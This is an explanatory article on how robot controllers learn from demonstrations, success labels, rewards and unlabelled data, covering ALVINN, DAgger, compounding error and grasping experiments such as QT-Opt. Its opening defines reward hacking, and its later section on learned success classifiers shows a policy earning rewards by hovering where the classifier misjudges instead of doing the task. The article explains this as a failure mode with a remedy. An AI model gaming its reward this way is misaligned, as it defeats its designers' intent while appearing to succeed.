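# Training robot controllers from labelled examples, from rewards and without supervision, and the role of reward functions

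## What a robot controller is and what it can be trained on

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. For a long time engineers wrote controllers entirely by hand, as equations and rules, but a controller can also learn from data. Researchers traditionally group learning methods by what the data contain. In supervised learning, every example includes the correct answer, which for a robot is the action it should have taken. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. In unsupervised learning, the data contain neither answers nor scores.

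The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. Someone has to write this rule or train a model to compute the reward instead, and the robot then learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when that behaviour is not what the designer wanted.

### An arm and a drawer

Researchers often test robot arms on opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, includes the instruction "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", and *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) reproduces its wording. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments on a drawer task of their own, and their numbers help illustrate the basic terms.

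At each moment the arm's cameras and joint sensors deliver an observation, and the controller responds with an action, a small movement of the arm or the gripper. The policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and it is the part of the controller that training changes. An attempt (also called an episode, rollout or trajectory) is one run from the starting position to the end. In the drawer experiments an attempt lasts 300 time steps. The policy computes a short chunk of actions, the arm carries out the first four, and the policy computes a new chunk from a new observation, so it makes 75 decisions per attempt. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open.

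All of this training took place in simulation, inside a program that computes how the arm and the drawers would move and touch. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explain that much robot learning happens in simulation because trial and error on a physical machine is often inefficient, unsafe or both. However, software usually can't replicate the real world exactly. In their survey, the more mature results often come from policies that went from the simulator to a real robot without further training. This has worked particularly well for walking and navigation, whose physics is comparatively easy to simulate. A simulator also gives the position of each drawer to the millimetre, whereas on a real cabinet a person or a sensor has to measure it.

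### What the recordings contain

Supervised training of a policy needs demonstrations, recordings of a person performing the task together with the action at each moment. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, had people steer a simulated arm with a 3D mouse and collected 50 demonstrations for every task. Each one has the form

(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …)

where o is an observation and a is the action that the person chose on the strength of it. Behaviour cloning trains the policy π to reproduce those actions. It minimises the sum, over all moments t of all demonstrations, of

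L( π(o₀, …, oₜ), aₜ )

where the loss L grows as the policy gives less probability to the person's action. The drawer appears nowhere in this formula. A policy can match the recorded actions closely on average and still close its gripper a centimetre short of the handle, and from there it faces situations that no demonstration covers, so that errors compound.

A success label contains much less information. After the arm has made its 75 decisions, the label records only whether the drawer opened, as 1 or 0. It doesn't show which decisions contributed to the result.

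A reward function can instead give a reward after every decision. Luo and colleagues define completion as the drawer's opening divided by 54 mm, capped at 1. In one version of their reward, each decision earns the resulting increase in completion. A pull that moves the drawer from 20 to 35 mm earns 15/54, or about 0.28, and a push that moves it back to 20 mm loses the same amount. Researchers call this a dense reward. Another version uses a sparse reward, which comes only with the outcome, so the arm receives its completion score once, after the last decision. If the drawer starts shut, both versions give the same total reward over an attempt.

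A controller can also be trained on recordings that have neither labels nor rewards, such as video of the arm moving about and a log of every motor command. These recordings are not demonstrations, because nobody has confirmed that the logged commands were the right ones.

### Correct actions and scores

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, explain the difference between an answer and a score with the example of a caller looking for mobile phone reception. The signal indicator shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the caller has to move around and compare spots. In the supervised version of the problem, somebody would tell the caller the best spot for each of several sample locations, and the caller would generalise from those.

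Whether a score of 0.6 is good depends on what the other actions would have scored, and the only way to find out is to try some of them, including worse ones. This is called exploration, and it trades off against using actions that already work.

When learning from rewards, the learner also produces its own data, whereas supervised examples come from a source it does not influence. If an arm never touches the handle, its data will contain only failed attempts. Under a sparse reward these all score zero, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues say they supply demonstrations because learning from sparse rewards is difficult.

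The kind of data that suits a task depends partly on what people can do. Barto and Dietterich observe that examples are available when people can perform a task easily but cannot spell out how, while scores help when people can hardly perform the task but can judge an attempt. They mention controlling a national power grid as a task where scores help. Opening a drawer is easy for people, and they can both demonstrate it and judge an attempt.

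An engineer can always turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem by giving a higher reward for a smaller loss, but this only makes the problem harder. There is no general way to do the reverse. Supervised learning reconstructs a function from examples of its output, while reinforcement learning looks for the input at which an unknown function is highest. Barto and Dietterich conclude from this that a model of the reward can be a poor approximation nearly everywhere and still be good enough, as long as it peaks at the right input.

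### Return, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, because each decision that passes before a reward arrives multiplies it by a discount γ, a number just below 1. Luo and colleagues use 0.999, so a reward at the 75th decision keeps about 93% of its value when measured from the first. With a discount of 0.9 it would keep about 0.04%, and opening the drawer would add almost nothing to the return.

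To show the arithmetic, suppose a shorter attempt has three decisions, a discount of 0.9, and a reward of 1 at the end if the drawer is open. The gripper grasps the handle, partly slips off it, but still pulls the drawer open.

| Decision | Reward | Return from here on | Predicted value before the action | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grips the handle | 0 | 0.81 | 0.40 | +0.23 |
| 2. Half slips off | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
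| 3. Pulls the drawer open | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The fourth column comes from a value function, which predicts the return from a given situation onward. The value function is typically another neural network that learns from earlier attempts, but the values here are invented. The predicted return is higher for an arm with a firm grip (0.70) than for one that has not yet reached the handle (0.40) or one that is losing its grip (0.50).

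The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function predicted. One way to compute it is to add the reward to the discounted value of the next situation and subtract the value of the present one. For the slip, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.25. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Because the attempt succeeded, labelling it only as a success would have counted the slip as a good action too.

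The estimate can also use the return that the arm actually went on to collect. The slip's value is then 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, because the arm recovered. This estimate does not depend on the next prediction being right, but luck and the skill of later decisions affect it. Practical systems blend the two estimates, and Luo and colleagues set their blend much closer to the actual return.

### One label, several uses

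Luo and colleagues also had 384 attempts at the drawer, of which the simulator labelled 91 as successes. An engineer could use labels like these in quite different ways.

The simplest way to use attempts labelled as successes or failures is to discard the failures and train the controller to imitate the successes. Stanford's *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, a 2026 lecture, describes training a base policy this way on all the successful attempts. This is supervised learning, even when the robot rather than a person produced the actions, and the label only determines which attempts go into the training set.

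Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier, a small model that takes a summary of the camera images from an attempt and outputs the probability that the attempt succeeded. This was also ordinary supervised learning, using labels on a few hundred attempts. They then used the classifier's output as the reward for reinforcement learning in new training runs of 5,040 unlabelled attempts each.

The label can also be the reward. The LIBERO tasks define their goals as tests that return 1 or 0, for example 1 when a drawer is open and 0 when it is not.

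Copying successes and paying for success are closer than the names suggest. The most basic reinforcement learning rule moves the policy's parameters in the direction

R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

averaged over attempts, where R is the return of the attempt and the gradient ∇ points toward making the action more probable. If R can only be 1 or 0, every failed attempt drops out, and what remains is the behaviour-cloning update on the successful ones. The methods part ways afterwards. Reinforcement learning repeats the step with fresh attempts from the changed policy, and once the engineer subtracts a value function from R, failures count too, by making the actions in them less probable.

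Some methods combine supervised and reinforcement learning. In one recipe from the Stanford lecture, a value function supplies the advantage of each recorded action, and a program reduces that advantage to a label of "good" or "bad". The policy then trains on the recordings as in behaviour cloning, with the label as an extra input that carries information about outcomes. Whether to call this supervised or reinforcement learning is largely a matter of taste, and describing what the label does is more informative.

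### Three things called "unsupervised"

The word "unsupervised" causes even more confusion, since roboticists apply it to activities that have little in common.

Unsupervised training can teach a network to extract visual features, which are compact numerical descriptions of what is in view, from large numbers of unlabelled images or videos. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the image encoder DINOv2 as the standard example and credits its features with capturing fine geometry, which helps when a gripper has to make precise contact. Learning features does not teach a robot how to act, so an arm with excellent features for drawer handles still won't have learned to pull one.

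Training without supervision can also mean learning to predict what happens next. Many researchers call this "self-supervised" learning because the next frame of the recording provides the correct answer for each prediction. If the recording includes the motor commands, the network can learn to predict the result of a particular action, and a planning program can use those predictions to compare actions before the arm moves. The program still needs a goal, such as an open drawer, to determine which action is better.

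Finally, it can mean learning behaviours without a task reward. The robot still learns by trial and error, but none of its rewards are for handling drawers or doing any other job. The engineers might reward it for reaching new situations or for producing behaviours that differ from one another. The robot learns a repertoire, perhaps of pushing, pulling and grasping, that a task reward can later select from. This is called unsupervised reinforcement learning, a slightly misleading name because there is usually some kind of reward.

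### How far each signal can take a robot

Large current policies combine several of these sources. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers commonly build one by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and training it further on robot demonstrations. According to the Stanford lecture, the training data often also includes videos of people, from which the model learns to predict motion, and questions about images.

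Demonstrations remain the core of that mixture, and they have a ceiling that the other signals lack.

| Signal | Who supplies it | Can it lead beyond the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action at each moment | A person steering the robot | Hardly; a perfect copy acts as the person did |
| Success label per attempt | A person watching, a sensor or a simulator | Yes, if the robot's attempts include something better |
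| Reward per step | An engineer's formula or a learned model | Yes, toward whatever the reward pays for |
| Neither | Nobody; cameras and logs are enough | Not by itself, since nothing defines better performance at a task |

According to the Stanford lecture, VLAs that learn by imitation often level off at around 80% success, while a robot that works on its own often needs more than 99%. The 80% figure is a rule of thumb, which the lecture illustrates with one model's results in unfamiliar rooms.

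The drawer experiments give a more controlled comparison. One policy finished its supervised training with ten passes over 167 demonstrations and then opened the drawer in 17.2% of 512 test attempts. Luo and colleagues trained it further by trial and error, using the simulator's completion score as the reward, and its success rate rose by an average of 13.9 percentage points over five training runs. They had chosen the drawer layout because the supervised policy sometimes succeeded on it and sometimes failed, so the trial-and-error training had successes to reinforce from the start.

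## Learning to drive by copying a human driver

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a van from images of the road. He named it ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. The van was the Navlab, a modified Chevy with a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers.

The first version, which Pomerleau (1989) described in *ALVINN*, had 1,217 inputs: a 30 × 32 pixel camera image, an 8 × 32 grid of range finder readings, and one number for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units representing turns from sharp left to sharp right, plus one unit for the road's current brightness. The correct answer for an image was the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead.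 Pomerleau encoded it as target values of 1.00 for the correct unit, 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for successive units on either side, and zero for the rest.

At this stage the network learned from artificial road scenes, without a human driver. Photographing real roads in every kind of weather and light was impractical, so a program drew 1,200 scenes by varying nearly 200 parameters, such as road width, curvature and shadows. After 40 passes through these scenes, the network came within two output units of the correct turn on about 90% of new artificial scenes. It then steered the Navlab along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Once the scene generator existed, the network learned to follow roads in half an hour of training. Colleagues had spent many months tuning conventional vision software to a similar level, although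 their software drove twice as fast.

When the artificial scenes curved less than the real road, the network steered badly in sharp bends. Drawing realistic multi-lane roads would also have required a far more complicated program.

### Five minutes of human driving

Pomerleau next let the network learn while a person drove the van. The camera image was the input, and the person's steering direction at that moment was the correct answer. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported that this training took under five minutes, and his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains the procedure. The network in the second paper was much smaller, with 960 camera inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, or a little under 5,000 connections.

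A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge, which a network needs when it drifts. Pomerleau solved this in software. For every camera image, the program made 14 more by shifting the view sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right. It moved the nearby road further across the picture than the distant road to keep the perspective right, and calculated the steering direction for each new image by adjusting the driver's to allow for the displacement.

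A long straight road could also cause problems, because a few hundred nearly identical images could train the network to go straight everywhere. The program therefore stored 200 scenes and replaced only 15 at a time. It replaced the ten scenes on which the network made the smallest errors, plus five chosen at random. The random replacements gradually removed scenes where the driver had steered wrongly. About 50 rounds were enough to train the network, while the person drove at roughly 4 miles per hour.

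Networks trained this way steered the van at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed, on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Pomerleau trained a separate network for each type of road. The drives covered up to half a mile and ended when the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection.

### Where the training loss applies

ALVINN's training from a human driver is an example of behaviour cloning. Written as an average, the loss that the policy π minimises is

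E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with situations s drawn from the expert's driving

where ℓ, the loss in a single situation, could be the squared difference between two steering angles, a simple 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, or log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action.

On the road, however, the situations the policy faces result from its own driving. This is unusual for supervised learning. When a network mislabels a photograph of a cat, the mistake has no effect on which photograph comes next. But if a network steers slightly too far left, the van ends up slightly left of where the driver would have been. The next image is then a little unlike the training images, and the network's answer to it is likely to be a little worse. If this answer is also too far left, the van moves further out, where the images are even less familiar. This process, which researchers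 call compounding error, can continue until the road is at the side of the picture and the training data no longer give any indication of what to do.

A small calculation shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of an error at each step of a 100-step drive, and any error puts the car off the road for good. The car leaves the road on about 63% of drives, and the expected number of steps off the road is

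Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37, for t from 1 to 100

If the car recovers at once, an error affects only the step on which it happens, and the expected number of affected steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The two cars have the same error rate on the road, and testing them on the expert's recordings would not show the difference between them.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let J be the expected total cost of a drive of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate in situations from the expert's driving. Then

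J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Roughly, the policy makes Tε errors on average along the expert's route, and each can spoil at most T steps, which gives a bound of T²ε. In the example, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 steps, which is loose because it covers the entire drive. The quadratic growth is easier to see with rarer errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a car that never recovers spends about 4.9 steps off the road in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, nearly four times as many.

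### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Pomerleau could invent recoveries because shifting a road image is simple geometry. A more general remedy is to let the learner drive, see where it ends up, and ask the expert what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It runs as follows:

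1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π₁.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for rounds i = 1, 2, …, N.
3. Form a mixed driver that uses the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the action of πᵢ otherwise.
4. Let the mixed driver complete some drives of T steps.
5. For every situation on those drives, record the action that the expert would have taken.
6. Add these pairs of situations and actions to D.
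7. Train the next policy, πᵢ₊₁, on everything in D by ordinary supervised learning.
8. After the last round, return the policy that did best in validation.

In the simplest version, the expert does all the driving in the first round (β₁ = 1) and none afterwards. The first round is therefore plain behaviour cloning, and later rounds add situations caused by the learner's own errors.

The guarantee for DAgger is

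J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. For a car that an expert can quickly bring back to the road, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action sends the car into a ravine, u is close to T and the cost again grows in proportion to T². The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a loss that is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A linear controller can meet the convexity requirement, but deep networks generally don't.

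Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to set it five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. With behaviour cloning, more laps by the person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

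In an experiment with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, in positions that the expert's data did not cover. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the controller learned to get unstuck.

DAgger requires the expert to move the joystick as though driving while the kart follows the learner's commands, which people find unnatural. With a real car, letting the learner continue can also be dangerous. A common alternative is for a person to watch and take control when the robot starts to go wrong. The recording of the takeover then becomes a demonstration of recovery. The household and factory robot π*0.6 learned partly from corrections like these.

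### Is more data from the expert enough?

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests if it uses the log loss, log(1/p). With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

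8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. The length of the drive does not appear. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether a drive has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The proof is based on whole drives instead of single steps. Until the learner first departs from the expert's actions, the two are on the same route, so the chance of at least one departure is the same whichever of them is driving. A drive with a departure loses at most R. Foster and colleagues show that minimising the log loss makes departures rare, and how rare depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length. The policy with a 1% error rate still departs on 63% of its drives, but the theorem guarantees that enough demonstrations lead the learner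 to a better policy.

The result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. It also assumes that the learner uses one set of parameters for all time steps, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the drive. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T and so does the shortfall, but only linearly. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better in general. When the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

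In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) argue that this analysis implicitly assumes the learner can match the expert's action exactly, which robots generally can't do. A learner can pick the expert's exact chess move most of the time, but a steering angle is a real number, so a policy that outputs 3.02 degrees instead of 3.00 has already departed from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple class of functions that a learner can approximate to within about 1/n from n samples, even though the chance of an exact match stays at zero. A robot's performance therefore depends on whether its small errors grow.

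Small errors can provably grow exponentially, even when the expert is smooth and predictable and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. For some such systems, the learned policy's error when it controls the system for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. This result covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, without knowing how the system responds to actions. It applies only if the learned policy is smooth, depends only on the present state, and adds either no random noise or the same noise in every state.

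A simplified version shows where the difficulty comes from. Let x be a car's distance from the centre line. In one possible world x multiplies by 1.1 at every step, in another it multiplies by −1.1, and the policy adds a correction of k times x. Setting k = −1.1 removes the deviation entirely in one world but multiplies it by −2.2 per step in the other, and no value of k shrinks it in both. An expert who keeps x at zero gives no clue about which world the car is in. (Both of these worlds are unstable if left alone. The full proof uses a more elaborate pair that are stable.)

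The theorems are consistent, since one requires exact matches and the other concerns actions that can't be matched exactly. Neither shows what will happen on a particular robot. Simchowitz and colleagues designed their systems to be hard, whereas Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walker with continuous joint commands and found that its shortfall did not grow with episode length.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works, with error growing only about linearly with T, if the expert's data spread smoothly over the states around the usual path and the expert's actions stabilise the system. Random disturbances during the demonstrations can create this spread. Pomerleau's shifted images did something similar for one variable, the van's sideways position.

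### The brake light and the obstacle

Sometimes a policy fits the demonstrations well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Two identical networks learn from the same images, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard masked brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is already on. The light predicts braking well in the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes, so it cannot signal when to start braking.

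de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, this extra information lowered the loss on unseen demonstrations and also lowered the score in actual play. They point to a similar pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the game GTA V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, yet it covered about half the distance and averaged 2.9 human interventions against 1.3.

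Pomerleau had guarded against a version of this problem in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs was the relative brightness of the road in the previous image, and one of its outputs was the brightness in the current image. The two are nearly always equal, so the network could have copied the input to the output. He therefore set that input at random early in training, until the network had learned to judge brightness from the picture.

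As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network with many different subsets of its inputs masked, then finding out which subset works. Recordings alone are not enough to identify that subset. The researchers can ask the expert about the situations in which the masked versions disagree most, or let the versions act and compare the rewards they collect. The second method needs a reward function, which plain imitation does not need.

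Demonstrations can cause trouble even when every one of them is correct. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and half the drivers steer 20 degrees left around it while the other half steer 20 degrees right. A policy that outputs a single angle a and trains on squared error minimises

(a + 20)² + (a − 20)² = 2a² + 800

which is smallest at a = 0, straight into the obstacle. More demonstrations of the same kind only make the policy more certain of this average. ALVINN's row of output units was less prone to the problem, because it could represent two separate hills. In the later version, the program steered toward the centre of the hill around the most active unit, so it would have chosen one side.

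### Chunks of actions and random starting points

The VLAs of 2025 and 2026 reduce these faults with a few techniques. Many divide the range of each motor command into bins and predict a probability for each bin, much as ALVINN's output units did. According to Xu and colleagues, recent designs are moving from bins toward diffusion, which the VLA RDT-1B uses, and a related technique called flow matching, which π0 uses. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers, and a network removes noise from them over several rounds to produce a sequence of motor commands. Flow matching trains a network to move the random numbers gradually toward a valid command. Some starting numbers lead to commands that steer left of the obstacle and others to commands that steer right, but few lead to the average of the two.

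A policy that made this choice again at every step could go left, then right, then left again. Predicting a chunk of actions makes it commit to one side for a while. It also makes the policy react less often to the consequences of its own errors. Xu and colleagues credit chunks with better stability and speed, and list π0.5, CoT-VLA and WorldVLA among the models that generate all of a chunk's actions in parallel.

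Simchowitz and colleagues compared the techniques on one of their deliberately hard systems. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error grew exponentially, as predicted. A diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of 4 or 8 improved it further and stopped the exponential growth. The demonstrator used only one strategy, so the improvement did not come from avoiding averaging different strategies. However, random commands worked better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled down unless something kept pushing it the wrong way. The experiment shows that chunks can stop errors from growing exponentially, but not how much they would help a real arm in a kitchen.

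One drawback of chunks is that the robot does not react to anything new until the current chunk ends. They also rely on the system staying stable for that long. For systems that are unstable without constant correction, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially with any policy trained only on the expert's recordings, however sophisticated its outputs. Diffusion also does not stop a policy from relying on a misleading brake light, because it changes how the policy represents actions, not which inputs it uses.

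More varied data address the problem more directly if they include recoveries from mistakes. Demonstrations from a thousand kitchens help a robot cope with a new kitchen, but if every demonstration is flawless, the robot has no example of how to recover when its grip slips. In the racing game, additional clean laps likewise did not improve the kart's driving.

It's also hard to tell from the recordings whether a fault remains. On the hard system, the loss on unseen demonstrations kept falling during training while the policy's error in actual use rose, so engineers have to run it to find out how good it is.

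## Learning to grasp from attempts marked as success or failure

ALVINN and the racing kart needed someone to supply the correct steering. A robot can instead practise by itself if something records whether each attempt worked. Grasping suits this because a sensor or camera can detect whether the gripper picked anything up. A dropped object also usually lands among the others, so the robot can try again.

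Three experiments between 2015 and 2018 trained robot arms on success labels of this kind. The first two used the labels for supervised learning, and the third used them as a reward.

### Random grasps at a table

Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, argued that people are a poor source of labels for grasping. A gripper can pick up most objects in many ways, so nobody can mark every possible grasp, and an unmarked spot isn't necessarily a bad one. People also tend to mark the handle of a cup, even if a gripper could hold the cup elsewhere.

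The robot, a two-armed Baxter, chose a random point near an object and a random angle, closed its gripper there and raised it by 20 cm. Force readings from the gripper then determined whether the attempt was labelled a success or a failure. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. In 700 hours the robot made 50,567 attempts on about 150 objects.

The network received a small patch of the camera image and predicted whether a grasp at its centre would succeed at each of 18 gripper angles from 0° to 170°. Each attempt tested only one angle, so training adjusted only the output for that angle and did not count the other 17 as failures. To choose a grasp, the robot scored many patches and used the highest-scoring combination of point and angle.

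Only about 8% of the random attempts succeeded, so a network that always predicted failure would have been right 92% of the time. Pinto and Gupta therefore tested on a balanced set of successes and failures. Their network was right on 79.5% of them, compared with 62% for a hand-written rule about object width. On the real robot, 66% of grasps succeeded on new objects and 73% on familiar ones. The robot chose each grasp before moving, and some grasps failed because the arm was imprecise.

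### Correcting the aim during the approach

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues let the arm correct its aim as it reached for the object. Between 6 and 14 arms at Google made over 800,000 attempts in two months. An attempt counted as a success if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This check missed thin objects, so the system also photographed the bin, had the arm drop whatever it was holding, and photographed the bin again. If the photographs differed, the arm had picked something up.

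The network received the current image and a proposed gripper movement, and predicted the probability that making this movement and then closing the gripper would succeed. An attempt with ten steps produced ten training examples. Each example paired the image at one step with the movement from the gripper's position at that step to where it finally closed, and was labelled with the success or failure of the whole attempt.

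To use these predictions, a program sampled 64 possible movements, kept the six with the highest predicted success and sampled 64 more around them. After three rounds, the arm began the best movement. The program repeated this process with a new image two to five times a second. The gripper closed once the predicted success of staying in place was at least 90% of that of the best movement.

On new objects, 20% of 100 grasps failed. When the arms chose each grasp in advance, with the same network design and training data, 43% failed. The arms also learned to press one finger into the middle of a soft object, such as a sponge, but to grip hard objects from both sides.

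The training examples treated several small movements as equivalent to one direct movement to the final position. This assumption is wrong if the gripper knocks something over on the way, and it meant the network could not learn to push an object on purpose. Levine and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to account for the effects of those earlier movements.

### The same label as a reward

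In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used seven robot arms to make 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, about 800 robot hours in total. They labelled each attempt a success or failure by comparing photographs taken before and after the gripper dropped whatever it held. The reward was 1 at the end of a successful attempt and −0.05 for each earlier step, to encourage speed. The policy could open and close the gripper at any moment and decide when to end the attempt.

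The network in QT-Opt is a Q-function, which predicts the return after taking action a in situation s. Its training target is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all possible next actions a′

where r is the reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the next situation. After the last action there is no next situation, so the target is simply the reward. For earlier actions, the target depends on the network's own prediction one step later, and over many updates the information about success spreads backward through the attempt.

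Suppose two blocks lie against each other, and a grasp would succeed 20% of the time, or 80% if the arm first pushed them apart (these rates are invented). With a discount of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.05 for the push, pushing is worth 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.67, while grasping immediately is worth 0.20. The push keeps its value even if the arm then fumbles the grasp, because the training target uses the best next action rather than the one the arm took. This also lets the network learn from old attempts by worse policies.

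If the network scores many actions with some error, the maximum score is likely to be an overestimate. To counter this, Kalashnikov and colleagues kept two older copies of the network and used the lower of their predictions in the target. In one comparison, this raised the success rate from 63% to 81%.

The final policy succeeded in 96% of 714 attempts on new objects. It learned to regrasp slipping objects, separate blocks before lifting one, and knock over a ketchup bottle that was easier to pick up lying down. In one test, researchers pushed a tennis ball away as the gripper was about to close. QT-Opt picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts, and the method of Levine and colleagues picked it up in 4 of 25.

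| | Pinto and Gupta | Levine and colleagues | Kalashnikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50,567 | Over 800,000 | 580,000, then 28,000 more |
| Robots | One, with two arms | 6 to 14 arms | 7 arms |
| Source of the label | Force sensor | Finger position and photographs | Photographs |
| Prediction | Success at each of 18 angles | Success of moving and then closing | Return after each action |
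| Success on new objects | 66% | 80% | 96% |

The three teams used different objects and grippers, so the last row is only a rough comparison. In QT-Opt's own test, the earlier Google method reached 78%. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference, because the QT-Opt policy also controlled the gripper and the earlier method did not.

### Training a classifier to supply the reward

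Photographs of a bin can show that an object has moved, but not whether a memory card sits properly in its slot. An engineer could write a check for each task, but it is often easier to train a success classifier, like the one for the drawer, on images of the finished task and of failed or unfinished attempts, and to give a reward of 1 whenever the classifier detects success.

Even an accurate classifier can produce many false rewards if the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of successes and 95% of failures, and 5% of attempts succeed. On average, 1,000 attempts include 50 successes, and the classifier rewards 47.5 of them. It also mistakenly rewards 5% of the 950 failures, which is another 47.5, so half of all rewards are false.

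| Attempts that really succeed | True rewards per 1,000 attempts | False rewards per 1,000 attempts | Share of rewards that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 5% |

If these mistakes were random, they would slow learning down but not misdirect it. A policy with a true success rate p would earn an average reward of

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.90p

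which is still highest when p is highest. However, a classifier's mistakes are not random. If it mistakes one image for a success, it will probably make the same mistake with similar images. Perhaps a gripper that hovers over the slot hides the missing card from the camera. A policy that always hovers there could earn a reward on every attempt, while one that really inserts the card 5% of the time earns a reward on under 10% of attempts. Reinforcement learning would make hovering more common.

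The classifier would still be 95% accurate on its original test images, because those came from other behaviour and may have included little hovering. A driving policy trained by cloning faces the same mismatch on an unfamiliar part of the road, but in grasping, training also rewards the policy for reaching situations that the classifier gets wrong.

### Adding the policy's own attempts as negatives

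*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier. A person supplies only examples of the desired outcome. The policy makes some attempts, and the classifier trains to distinguish the person's examples from the situations the policy reached. The policy then trains on the new reward, and the cycle repeats. If the policy starts to hover over the slot, images of hovering are added to the negative examples and the reward for hovering falls.

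The classifier has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a | s) )

where p is a learned score for how well a situation and action match the successful examples, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. The first part favours outcomes like the examples, and the second favours less predictable actions, which encourages exploration.

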